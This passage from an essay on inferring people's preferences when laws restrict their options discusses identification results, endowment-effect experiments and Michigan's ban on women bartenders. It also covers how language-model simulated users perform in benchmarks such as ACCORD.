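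She can build up the whole joint distribution of wishes and access by repeating this in smaller steps over more distances and pass marks. She needs both shifters because distance shows how keen people are only if they already have access, and the pass mark shows who has access only among people keen enough to enter. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to any number of options by adding them one at a time. They also show how to estimate $g$, the effect of distance on value, by comparing how many people move from A to B when A is further away with how many move from B to A when B is further away. They apply the method to kidney dialysis clinics in California, where the shifters are a patient's distance from a clinic and how unusually full the clinic is.

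The analyst can learn about wishes and access only over the range in which the shifters vary. If no pass mark is below 50, she learns nothing about the wishes of people who would score 40. To predict what everyone would choose from a larger set of options, she needs either further assumptions or shifters that vary very widely.

This is a serious limit where the law bars people outright. No exam score would have got most Michigan women a bartender's licence, so the useful variation has to come from the ban itself. Michigan's act provided some through its population threshold of 50,000. Women's legal access to bartending differed between cities just above and just below the threshold, while their tastes probably differed very little, so those cities could be compared.

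### A second population with the same choices

Agarwal and Somaini also prove that an analyst needs the choice-set shifter unless she adds other restrictions. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the preference shifter is unrelated to anything she can't see, that she knows exactly how it affects value, that it takes every possible value, and that people's valuations have a smooth distribution. Even under these favorable assumptions, choices do not identify the distribution of preferences if the choice-set shifter never varies and, over some range of valuations, the probability that a person lacks at least one option is above some fixed positive minimum.

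The proof constructs a second population that makes the same choices as the first. It starts with the people who have the same incomplete choice set, $O$. Among those who value the available options equally, it changes how much they value the missing ones. None of them can choose a missing option, so this changes none of their choices, whatever the value of the preference shifter.

To write this down, let $f(u)$ be the density of people with valuations $u$, and let $P(O \mid u)$ be the share of them who have the set $O$. Pick a small function $a(u)$ whose average, weighted by $f$, is zero across the valuations of the missing options. The second population is

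$$\tilde f(u) = [1 - a(u)]\, f(u), \qquad \tilde P(O \mid u) = \frac{P(O \mid u) - a(u)}{1 - a(u)}$$

and for every other choice set $O'$, $\tilde P(O' \mid u) = P(O' \mid u)/[1 - a(u)]$. Multiplying density by share shows that the number of people with valuations $u$ and set $O'$ is the same in both populations. The number with set $O$ changes by $-a(u)f(u)$, which cancels out across the missing options.

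The top and bottom rows of the earlier table are a crude example of such a pair. In the top row, 300 of every 1,000 people want to enter the trade but have no licence. If all 300 stopped wanting to, the population would match the bottom row, but the entry records and the licence register would stay the same.

Preferences and constraints can be hard to tell apart even when the analyst sees the choice sets. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery app. Half its users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app also lists a third restaurant, which nobody orders from, and shows it mostly to the sushi lovers. Of the users who see three restaurants, 90 percent order from the sushi place, compared with 10 percent of those who see two. An analyst might conclude that the third restaurant makes the sushi place look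 better, although it changed nobody's order. Wang proves that if menus can depend on preferences, perfectly consistent people could produce any pattern of choices.

Wang addresses this by calculating bounds from both how often each menu appears and what people choose from it. For the app, the bounds show that exactly half the users prefer the sushi place to the pizzeria, because everyone could order from both. The same method reveals much less about preferences for the licensed trade, because people without a licence never had the option of choosing it.

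### The same ambiguity in reward inference

In reward inference, many rewards can explain the same behaviour even when nothing is forbidden. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this is true even if the analyst knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in every situation. With $n$ situations and $k$ possible actions in each, the reward has $nk$ unknown values. The action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, $n$ fewer than needed to determine the reward. The ambiguity arises because an action can appeal to someone for its own sake or for what it leads to.

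For example, suppose a school leaver chooses an apprenticeship over a shop job with odds of 3 to 1. Under the noisy choice rule with $\beta = 1$, the apprenticeship is worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more to her than the shop job. She might like the work that much more. Or she might like it less than shop work by 1, but value the licence it leads to at 2.1. Her choices would be the same until the apprenticeship stopped leading to a licence. She would then still choose it 75 percent of the time if she preferred the work, but only 27 percent of the time if she had wanted the licence.

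Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an analyst can recover a reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices, by observing behaviour under that reward in two suitably different environments. The environments can differ in what actions lead to or in how much weight the future gets. They are suitable if any change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, would alter behaviour in at least one of them.

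In practice, the environments also have to differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a yes-or-no test of whether they differ is not enough. It measures the angle between the two sets of reward changes that the environments fail to reveal. The larger this angle, the better the recovered reward works in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of measure to set up environments for an experiment. In the apprenticeship example, cutting the chance of getting a licence from 100 to 95 percent would hardly help. Someone who wanted the licence would choose the apprenticeship 73 percent of the time instead of 75, and random variation in a sample of 400 choices could easily hide that difference.

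The second environment also has to change the constraint that might explain the choice. Watching a Michigan waitress in another city with the same ban would provide no new evidence about whether she wanted to tend bar.

Constraints make the ambiguity worse. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an example with two actions, worth 0 and 2. Without a constraint, a noisy chooser takes the better action 88 percent of the time, but a rule caps it at 75 percent. Suppose the better action is working behind a bar, the other is waiting tables, and a permit allows at most three bar shifts in four. An analyst who ignores the cap will estimate from the 3-to-1 odds that bar work is worth about 1.1 more, and will predict that lifting the cap would change nothing. But under the cap, a worker would work the same shifts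 whether the difference was 1.1, 2 or 20, so an analyst who knows about it can conclude only that bar work is worth at least 1.1 more.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens whenever a constraint is active, meaning that the person is right up against the limit. With one such constraint and this kind of noise,

$$\{\text{rewards that fit}\} = \{\text{rewards that would fit without the constraint}\} + \{c\,\Psi : c \ge 0\}$$

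where $\Psi$ records how much each action counts towards the limit. The analyst can make the restricted action as attractive as she likes without changing the predicted behaviour.

A tighter cap leaves an even wider range of preferences possible. If the permit allowed one bar shift in 100 and the worker used it fully, the analyst could conclude only that bar work was worth at most 4.6 less than waiting tables, so she might strongly prefer either job. As the cap approaches a complete ban, even this lower limit on the value of bar work disappears.

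The ambiguity matters most when the law changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a recovered reward must equal the true reward, up to a constant, before an analyst can rely on it to predict behaviour both in slightly different environments and under every possible limit, including none. When there is more than one situation and no reward is ruled out in advance, behaviour in a single environment is never enough to identify the reward that precisely.

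### A prohibition or a fine

The survey by Liu and colleagues has an example in which two explanations fit the same choice of route but lead to different predictions. A traveller always takes a long route worth 9 instead of a short one worth 10. A point on the short route may be closed, or passing it may carry a penalty slightly more than 1, say 1.5, which reduces the short route's value to 8.5. If the long route's value later falls to 8, the traveller will switch to the short route if there is a penalty, but will still take the long one if the point is closed.

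In law, this is the difference between a prohibition and a fine. Suppose a woman could earn $10 a shift tending bar or $9 waiting tables, and she waits tables. Perhaps the law makes bartending impossible for her. Perhaps she could do it but would have to pay a fine of $1.50 a shift. But she might also just dislike the work, and would need an extra $1.50 to put up with it. Her choice fits all three explanations, and it takes two kinds of change to tell them apart:

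| Why she waits tables | If table pay falls to $8 | If the law is repealed and table pay stays at $9 |
|---|---|---|
| The law makes bartending impossible | She still waits tables | She tends bar |
| Bartending carries a $1.50 fine | She tends bar | She tends bar |
| She dislikes bartending by $1.50 | She tends bar | She still waits tables |

The pay cut separates the prohibition from the other two explanations, but the analyst needs the repeal to tell whether she was avoiding a fine or unpleasant work. The pay cut also can't fully establish a prohibition, because if she keeps waiting tables at $8, a fine of $2.50 would explain her choice just as well.

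Bhattacharya and Martin show that any population in their class of models whose choice sets don't change with prices and incomes has a counterpart that makes exactly the same choices. In the counterpart, everyone has every option but attaches a very low value to the options that were closed in the first population. They conclude that an analyst can work out how much money would compensate people for a price rise without knowing which population she is looking at, because the answer is the same for both. Similarly, a cut in bartenders' pay doesn't directly affect a waitress, whether the law bars her from the job or she would never take it.

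This result is useful for taxes and subsidies, but it holds only while choice sets stay the same. A correction for an entitlement is usually meant to predict what would happen if the law changed those sets. Repealing the ban would matter a great deal to a waitress who wanted to tend bar and not at all to one who hated the idea.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Every estimate of preferences relies on assumptions, and enough of them remove the ambiguity. Agarwal and Somaini mention two approaches that don't need a choice-set shifter. One specifies how choice sets form, and the other assumes that people care only about an option's general characteristics and have no special taste for the option itself. Wang gets a unique answer from several markets with different tastes, if the same rule assigns menus in all of them and depends only on what each person is predicted to choose. Schlaginhaufen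 and Kamgarpour get a unique answer by restricting the rewards they consider. In the licensed trade, it is enough to assume that half the population hold a licence and that licences are unrelated to wishes.

Some of these assumptions are very reasonable in the right setting. If a statute says that officials allot licences by lottery, the analyst has good grounds for assuming that who gets a licence is unrelated to what people want. But when such an assumption is false, the analyst often cannot tell from the choices.

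Looking for asymmetries in how demand responds to prices can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about whether people lack options. Bhattacharya and Martin describe a market with three options, all open to everyone, in which an extra dollar is worth $1 + \lambda$ times as much to people who choose option 1. A rise in the price of option 1 then affects demand for option 2 by $1 + \lambda$ times as much as the same rise in the price of option 2 affects demand for option 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first effect is 50 percent larger, and an analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever people choose would wrongly infer that some options were missing. An analyst could also overlook missing options, because if a dollar is worth the same whatever people choose and their choice sets don't respond to prices, the effects are symmetric even when many people lack options.

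A simulation can't show whether such an assumption holds for real people. If the designer makes a dollar worth the same to every simulated chooser, the test is another inverse crime. The method won't raise this false alarm, but its success isn't evidence of how real shoppers value money.

Simulating a variety of populations doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a designer creates 100 populations, each with an entry rate of 30 percent. In 90 of them, 60 percent want the trade and half hold a licence. In the other 10, 30 percent want it and everyone holds a licence. A correction that assumes half are licensed has an average error of 3 percentage points. If the designer swaps the 90 and the 10, the same correction has an average error of 27 points. A machine-learning system trained on the first collection to minimize squared error would estimate that 57 percent want the trade whenever the entry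 rate is 30 percent. It would score well on new populations drawn from the same mix, but only because it had learned the designer's mix.

A more informative test would use pairs of populations that produce identical records, which can be built using the construction in Agarwal and Somaini's proof. No single answer can be right for both populations in a pair, so the designer can check whether a method reports the uncertainty. If 30 percent of people enter a trade and the method has no information about who holds a licence, it should report that anywhere from 30 to 100 percent may want to enter. A range of 59.8 to 60.2 percent must depend on an assumption that can't be tested with the records. The designer can then add records from after the trade opened to everyone, with people's wishes held fixed, and see whether the method now distinguishes the two populations.

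## When an entitlement changes what people want

The program stores each simulated person's wish separately from her licence, so a designer can open the trade to everyone without changing anyone's wishes. In real people, holding a licence may itself make someone keener on the trade. She would then have one preference with the licence and another without it, leaving no single preference for a correction to recover. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it would count as a change in preference at all.

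### Mugs and chocolate bars

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on ownership. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave one class of Canadian students a coffee mug each. The students kept the mugs while they filled in a short questionnaire, and could then swap them for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class got the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. A third class started with nothing and chose between the two.

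| Given at the start | Students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If the classes had similar tastes and the starting item made no difference, about the same share of each class should have ended up with a mug. The gap of 79 points between the first two rows implies that at least 79 percent of students would have kept whichever item they got. At most 10 percent would have wanted the mug either way.

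Even so, the students may not have felt strongly. In their review *The Endowment Effect*, Ericson and Fuster (2013) point out that a small change in value can flip many choices if people start out nearly indifferent, and here both items cost about the same. Knetsch measured the size of the effect in a second experiment with 80 students. Those who started with chocolate valued it at about $1.83 on average, compared with $0.90 for those who started with money.

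The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Let $m$ and $c$ be the values of the mug and the chocolate to a student who owns the mug. Keeping it gives her $m$. If she swaps, she gets $c$, plus some extra pleasure from the gain, minus some extra pain from the loss. She therefore swaps only if

$$c + \eta c - \eta\lambda m > m$$

where $\eta$ is the weight she puts on gains and losses, and $\lambda$, which is greater than one, is how much more losses count. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the chocolate has to be worth more than one and a half times as much as the mug. In this model, the starting item changes what she chooses but leaves $m$ and $c$ alone. So whether her preference changed depends on whether "preference" means those two values or the ranking she acts on.

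### Ownership or procedure

Knetsch's students had to hold up a coloured sheet of paper if they wanted to trade. Some may have felt that returning a gift was rude, or guessed that the experimenter had given them the better item. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"*, tested whether misunderstandings like these explain the related finding that sellers of a mug ask for more than buyers will pay. The gap disappeared when they trained people in the bidding procedure and kept the answers anonymous. Two years later, they studied swaps and found that the reluctance to trade mostly or completely disappeared when they told people that chance had decided who got what, stopped stressing ownership and collected choices on a form.

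Other studies raised doubts about this explanation. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used similar training and still found a gap, even among people who had made no plainly bad choices in the practice rounds. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lottery tickets under the same procedures. They also found no gap for mugs under a version of the older procedures, so the training may not explain its absence. Plott and Zeiler replied that irrational choices and distorted beliefs about the odds had contaminated the lottery results.

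Knetsch and Wong (2009), in *The endowment effect and the reference state*, ran three versions of the swap experiment. Students showed no reluctance to trade in the first, which was close to Plott and Zeiler's. They were moderately reluctant in the second, where the form described a swap more clearly as giving something up and students got their items according to their ID numbers. They were very reluctant in the third, where they held an item but knew that they did not own it yet. The third version differed in other ways too, since nobody told those students that the assignment was random. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with the view that legal ownership causes the reluctance. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, make a related criticism of the standard experiments, where sellers usually handle the item and buyers don't.

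People may also become more attached to something when they expect to keep it. Ericson and Fuster gave everyone a mug and told them they had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Of those given a 10 percent chance, 23 percent wanted to swap, compared with 57 percent of those given a 90 percent chance. But Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, varied only expectations and found no evidence that these alone could reproduce Knetsch's result.

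The dispute is still open. Zeiler (2018) lists many theories in *What explains observed reluctance to trade?* and thinks perhaps only a few can safely be ruled out. It seems clear that people are often reluctant to give up what they have, but doubtful that ownership alone makes them reluctant within minutes of getting it.

The first few minutes of holding a licence hardly matter. Someone who has held one for ten years has probably trained for the work, bought tools and got used to the life. As Ericson and Fuster note, such habits and investments can make people reluctant to give something up even if the instant effect is an artefact of the laboratory. A designer therefore has good reason to test corrections on simulated choosers whose preferences change with the licences they hold, but not to set the size of that change at Knetsch's 79 points.

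### Does the law change preferences?

Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, draws on these experiments to argue that sometimes no preference exists apart from the law. The first of the argument's two premises is that how much people value a right depends partly on whether the law has given it to them. Sunstein cites Knetsch's mug experiment and a survey in which hunters would pay an average of $247 to save a duck habitat but wanted $1,044 to accept its loss.

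The second premise is that the law has to give the right to somebody. A government that lets a railway pollute has given it a right to pollute, even if the government appears to be leaving people alone, and it will stop the neighbours if they try to block the trains. So nobody can discover what people would want before the law assigned the right, and a government can't claim it is merely satisfying the preferences it finds.

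The second premise resembles Hale's account of property and seems correct. But the argument depends on the first premise, because it would not matter who held the right if people wanted clean air equally in either case. The best reply is that people can put different prices on the same thing without wanting anything different. For instance, a hunter's income limits what he can pay but not what he can demand. Sunstein concedes that some explanations of the gap leave preferences constant, but thinks they don't seem sufficient. Plott and Zeiler's results make that judgement less secure than it was in 1993. Even if it is right, Sunstein claims only that preferences *sometimes* depend on the law, which doesn't settle whether a given person's wish to tend bar does.

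Arlen and Kornhauser (2021), in *Does the Law Change Preferences?*, use a stricter definition. They define a preference as a ranking of options that takes everything into account, which people build from criteria such as cost, taste or the welfare of others. A law changes someone's preferences only if it changes her criteria or how she combines them. For example, a diner who has always avoided eating highly sentient animals might give up octopus after reading how intelligent octopuses are. Her preferences haven't changed under this definition, because she is applying the same criteria to new information.

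Arlen and Kornhauser then examine three ways other scholars think laws against harmful conduct change preferences. A ban on bribery might persuade people that bribery does serious harm. It might persuade them that bribery is immoral, or that others will think so. Or it might lead them to become more honest, because honest people attract better business partners. In the first two cases, they argue, the law changes only beliefs about bribery. Someone who cares only about her own wealth will still pay a bribe if she expects to get away with it. In the third, she can attract the same business partners without caring about honesty, by behaving well wherever they might notice.

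They treat the endowment effect the same way. If people hold on to things because they fear regretting a trade, a law that gives them a right changes how much regret they expect but not their preferences.

Once the criteria in this definition include avoiding guilt, shame and regret, an analyst can treat nearly any new wish as a new belief about what would cause those feelings. Arlen and Kornhauser also acknowledge that the preferences an analyst attributes to people are usually basic only to the choices under study. An analyst studying jobs may well work with rankings of jobs. If a licence moves bartending from second to first in a woman's ranking, that analyst has to record a change in her preferences, whether or not her deeper criteria changed.

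Their conclusion is also limited to the short run. They accept that laws against discrimination, if enforced, could lead children to make friends across racial lines and grow up without their parents' prejudices. They attribute this to the changed upbringing and not directly to the law, but a correction has to account for the change in preferences in either case.

Arlen and Kornhauser's distinction is still useful because it requires the analyst to ask why a licence changes someone's ranking. Licence holders' wishes are better informed than other people's if they like the trade more because they have tried it, but only different if they just hate giving things up.

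### When a correction and a reform agree

Suppose a lottery gives half the population a licence, and holding one makes some people keener to enter the trade. Among people without a licence, 60 percent want to enter, compared with 75 percent of licence holders. The share who enter is half of 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. The simple correction from the original licensed-trade example divides this by 0.5 and returns 75 percent. When the designer then licenses everyone and lets their wishes adjust, 75 percent enter.

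The correction has passed the test of predicting what happens when the law changes. But just before the reform, the share of the whole population who wanted the trade was

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 75\% = 67.5\%$$

The correction's estimate that 75 percent of people wanted the trade was 7.5 points too high before the reform. Among people without a licence it was 15 points too high, but giving them licences then made more of them want the trade. If the designer had instead taken every licence away, 60 percent would have wanted it. The figures of 67.5, 75 and 60 percent all correctly describe the same people under different laws. The correction matched the result of the reform, which shows that it can predict this reform, but not that 75 percent is the true preference.

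The match also depends on when the designer counts. If wishes take years to adjust, 67.5 percent enter as soon as the trade opens and the share later rises to 75 percent, so a correction that looks wrong in the first year would look right by the tenth.

An analyst who didn't know about the lottery could also confuse this population with one whose wishes never change. Suppose 67.5 percent of people want the trade whatever the law says, but people who want it are more likely to get licences, so 75 percent of licence holders want it and 60 percent of everyone else does. Both populations would produce the same entry records and the same results in a survey of everyone's wishes. When the trade opens, however, entry in the population with fixed wishes stops at 67.5 percent. A correction that returns 75 percent is therefore right about the reform's effect where wishes change and wrong where they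 are fixed.

The correction can instead underestimate entry after a reform if people respond to the licences around them rather than their own. Suppose half of people hold a licence, and 70 percent of both licensed and unlicensed people want to enter the trade. A reform then gives everyone a licence, and 80 percent want to enter because the work has come to seem normal. Entry before the reform is 35 percent, which the correction raises to 70 percent. This matches what people wanted before the reform but is 10 points below entry after it. The lottery doesn't help, because winners and losers see the same people at work.

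### What a designer can do

One option is to plant preferences that vary with the entitlement. In the logit model, the designer can write the value of the trade as

$$V = \alpha + \delta L$$

where $L$ is 1 for people with a licence and 0 for everyone else. Keeping $\alpha$ at 0.41, the value of the trade in the original example, and setting $\delta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ gives the 60 and 75 percent, so a licence doubles the odds that someone wants the trade. Setting $\delta$ to zero brings back fixed wishes.

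Nobody knows how large the effect is for real licences, so the designer should try a range of values. Some should probably be negative, to represent people who want a thing more when they can't have it. Sunstein knew of no evidence for this in 1993, but *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* treats some people's attraction to the item they don't have as a real preference rather than a mistake. That paper reports an exchange experiment with 607 people and a preregistered replication with 417.

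The designer should also record what each person would want with a licence and without one, because averages hide how many people change their minds. In one population of 100 people, 60 might want the trade either way, 15 only with a licence, and 25 never. In another, 50 might want it either way, 25 only with a licence, 10 only without one, and 15 never. In both populations, 60 percent want the trade without a licence and 75 percent want it with one. But a licence changes the wishes of 15 people in the first and 35 in the second, which matters a great deal to a system that advises people one at a time.

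When what people want depends on the law, a score means nothing until the designer specifies the legal baseline, which is the law under which she measures what they want. For example, a correction could estimate "the share who would want the trade ten years after the law had licensed everyone, if they expected to keep the licence", because "the share who want the trade" is too vague.

She can also score against several baselines. The table compares the correction with a survey that accurately measures everyone's present wishes.

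| Legal baseline | Share who want the trade | Correction (75%) | Survey (67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a licence | 60% | 15 points too high | 7.5 points too high |
| Half have one, as now | 67.5% | 7.5 points too high | Exact |
| Everyone has one | 75% | Exact | 7.5 points too low |

The naive estimate of 37.5 percent is at least 22.5 points too low in every row, so the designer can reject it without choosing a baseline. She can't rank the other two methods without one. Averaging the rows would put the survey ahead, with a mean error of 5 points against 7.5, but that ranking depends on giving each baseline equal weight.

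### Choosing the baseline

Sometimes the purpose of the estimate determines which wishes to use. A licensing board that wants to know how many people will enter after a reform needs to know what people will want after it. The choice becomes a moral one when someone uses the estimate to judge whether the reform is good for people.

By Knetsch's figures, if a university gave every student a mug, about 89 percent would prefer it to the chocolate, and if it gave them all chocolate, about 90 percent would prefer the chocolate. Either policy would look like a success if judged by the preferences it produces. The students who started with nothing offer a more neutral standard, and they split 56 to 44 between the mug and the chocolate. But if Sunstein is right, legal rights often have no such starting point, because the law must either let the railway pollute or let the neighbours stop it.

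Judging a law by people's present wishes has the advantage of taking people as they are, but it can justify a ban simply because the ban has led the people it shuts out to stop wanting what it forbids. Sunstein thinks that preferences adapted to limited options may deserve less weight for this reason. Using the wishes people would have after a reform avoids that problem, but then a government could defend almost any policy that people would learn to like. Some of the scholars whom Arlen and Kornhauser discuss object that a law that changes basic wants intrudes on people's autonomy. Others would ask whether total welfare is higher after the change, though anyone who measures welfare by preference satisfaction still has to decide which preferences to use.

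Facts about why wishes differ can narrow the choice of target. If people without a licence avoid the trade only because they wrongly believe it is dangerous, most of us would give more weight to what they would want if they knew the truth. But no experiment shows that a false belief should disqualify a wish while a habit should not. A score measures how far an estimate is from the target the designer picked, not whether she picked the right target.

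The Goesaerts are an easy case because they wanted to tend bar while the law forbade it. It is much harder to say whether the ban harmed a woman who grew up under it and never considered the work. The answer depends partly on whether the wish she would have had without the ban should count, and a designer who assigns her a single fixed preference has already taken a position on that.

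## Language models as simulated choosers

So far, each simulated person has been a row in a table that records how much she values a job and whether she holds a licence, and a formula computes her choice from the two. A designer can instead have a language model play her. The model's instructions might describe a 30-year-old waitress who would rather tend bar, hasn't told anyone, and would take a shop job if she couldn't tend bar. The AI system under test then talks to her and has to work out what she wants.

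The instruction can also include the law, but it is safer to enforce the law in the software. A model told that its character cannot legally work as a bartender may still accept a bar job. The software can prevent this with a simulated licensing office that rejects every ineligible application.

A character played by a language model can also do things that a formula can't. She may mention the licensing rule only if someone asks, or drop the subject. She may be embarrassed at having been refused and say that she never liked late nights. A system that believes this excuse makes the same mistake as the analyst of the Michigan records, but bases it on her words instead of her job. The model may also behave in ways the designer never planned, which can expose weaknesses in a correction that the designer wouldn't have thought to test.

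### The instruction and the preference behind the choices

A designer who writes a preference into a language model's instructions has to check how it affects the model's choices. A formula doesn't need this check because it produces choices directly from the planted preference.

Language models seem to have preferences of their own. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 leading models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models favoured similar tasks. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis to estimate the penalties that models attached to different outcomes, then asked the models to adopt penalties set by a user. Many models were fairly consistent, but they had significant trouble adopting the new penalties. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional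 Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that simulated users also have trouble keeping to the goals and profiles in their instructions.

An alternative to instructing the model is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself through further training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to give a model a chosen tolerance for risk, and the model's choices closely matched the target. This method is more precise than an instruction but much less convenient for a designer who wants a thousand simulated people with different tastes.

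A researcher who doesn't check whether the characters act on the preferences she gave them may blame the correction for the simulator's mistakes. Suppose she instructs 600 of 1,000 characters to want the licensed trade and 400 not to, then gives out 500 licences by lottery. The model is too agreeable, so a quarter of the characters who shouldn't want the trade enter it anyway if they have a licence. About 350 characters enter, 300 who should want the trade and 50 who shouldn't. The simple correction divides 35 percent by 0.5 to get 70 percent, 10 points above the 60 percent she specified. But 700 of these characters would enter if everyone had a licence, so the correction described their behaviour accurately and the error came from the simulator.

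The designer could find this out by first giving every character a licence and counting who enters. But *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing one condition in a simulated experiment can also change hidden traits of the people the model plays, so the two conditions compare different people. A model might play a woman without a licence as older or more resigned than the same woman with one. The paper recommends checking an outcome that the change should not affect. The designer could ask both versions of the character how many siblings she has, and be suspicious if the answers differ systematically. Spelling out the relevant traits in the instruction also substantially reduced these unintended changes.

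### Users who can't have their first choice

*ACCORD* (2026) tests AI assistants that shop or book travel for a user simulated by the model GPT-5.1. One simulated user wants strawberry protein powder but would accept vanilla if strawberry were unavailable. GPT-5.1 is instructed not to mention this fallback until the assistant reports that strawberry is unavailable. Such users resemble people facing a legal ban in that they want something they can't get and don't volunteer what they would take instead.

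There are 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. In the travel scenarios, no flight or hotel on offer satisfies the user's first preference, and only one option satisfies the fallback and everything else the user wants. The designers also added a decoy that meets the user's other preferences but not the fallback, so an assistant that never learns the fallback can't find the right option by elimination.

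Each preference is worth up to one point. The assistant gets the full point for an unavailable first choice if its purchase or booking satisfies the fallback. The table compares these scores with those for ordinary preferences that the user held back until the assistant asked. It covers only conversations in which the assistant finished the task.

| Assistant | Shopping, had to ask | Shopping, first choice unavailable | Travel, had to ask | Travel, first choice unavailable |
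|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The assistants did worse in nearly every case when a user's first choice was unavailable, and much worse in travel. Even the best assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30 percent of scenarios. Making the assistants consider their own uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve their results. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

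The scoring misses an error that matters for entitlements. Because the test ends with the purchase, an assistant that buys vanilla gets full marks even if it makes the Michigan mistake and concludes that the user likes vanilla best. A designer could fix this by adding a second shopping trip after strawberry comes back into stock. An assistant that understood the first trip would offer strawberry, and one that mistook the fallback for a preference would order vanilla again.

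The researchers also tested whether the simulated users followed their instructions. When GPT-5.1 revealed a fallback, it did so too early 16.4 percent of the time in shopping and 12.5 percent in travel. After the first choice was shown to be unavailable, it accepted the fallback 96.8 percent of the time in shopping and 88.9 percent in travel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never revealed a fallback early, but the researchers used GPT-5.1 because it was cheaper and did about as well overall. Claude was also the judge in these tests, so the comparison may favour it.

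Revealing the fallback early makes the assistant's job easier, because it doesn't have to discover the problem first. An early reveal would do more damage in a test of entitlements, because it would disclose what the correction is supposed to infer. For example, a woman who says at the outset that she would settle for waiting tables has disclosed that it isn't her first choice.

### Checking that the planted preference is there to find

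Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked their simulated users more thoroughly in *Why Bother Me Again?*. Their benchmark tests whether a personal AI assistant can remember how someone likes to be helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash plays four users based on characters from two television comedies, each with 99 sessions over four simulated months. A user might want the assistant to ask before messaging anyone else. The instructions forbid the user to announce this preference, so the assistant has to learn it from reactions, such as an objection after it sends a text without asking.

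| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader identify the preference from the conversation? | 112 sessions, two human readers | Yes, in 99.3 percent |
| Does the user give the preference away improperly? | 1,839 sentences selected from about 48,800 | No leaks found |
| Does the user keep to the script? | A tenth of the learning sessions, two human readers | No departures found |

The first result is partly due to the instructions, which require the simulated user to approve or object as soon as the assistant does something relevant to the preference. Real people often put up with things in silence. The 99.3 percent figure is good evidence that the test is fair, because it shows that the answer can be found, but it doesn't mean that real users would make their wishes so clear.

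In this audit, a leak was a preference announced without any prompting from the assistant, or a reference to an earlier session during a final test. The researchers searched for suspicious phrases and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the matches and their context. They reviewed about 300 sentences themselves. To catch leaks the search had missed, the model also read 450 sentences drawn at random from the rest and found none. That result is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.7 percent, or roughly 300 sentences in the whole collection. So many leaks seem unlikely, since other checks screened every message before the assistant saw it.

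Li and colleagues also worried that an assistant might recognise the television characters and guess their preferences, so they changed the names, workplaces and places. A model that could identify a character guessed 53.2 percent of the preferences correctly, compared with 46.4 percent when the profile was disguised and 45.2 percent expected by chance. A test set in 1940s Michigan would have the same problem, because a model trained on text about the Goesaerts could guess that the woman it is talking to wants to tend bar. An invented trade and law would be safer.

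Assistants with no memory, the benchmark's version of the naive estimate, picked the right setting 49.6 percent of the time. Assistants that were given the answer, its version of the oracle estimate, picked it about 99 percent of the time. The best memory system reached 59.2 percent, and the other three stayed at about 50. The assistants could nearly always select the right setting once they had the preference, so their trouble was in learning and recalling it.

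An entitlement test would need to run the visibility check under two laws. When the trade is open to everyone, readers should be able to tell which characters want it. When it is closed, readers should learn that a character wants it only if the instruction allows the character to mention it.

### Test subjects and stand-ins

These checks establish that a simulated person follows her instructions, but not that she resembles real people. Testing a correction doesn't require that resemblance, because the model serves as a *test subject*. The designer plants a preference, and the correction passes if it finds that preference. Other researchers use models as *stand-ins* for real people, to estimate what they want without asking them. A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still be wrong in this role, because the right answer depends on what those people want.

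Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that simulated users usually receive a goal, which fixes their willingness to act in advance. A test subject needs this fixed willingness, but a stand-in for a real person has to lose interest when that person would, and Chen found that models often don't. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message.

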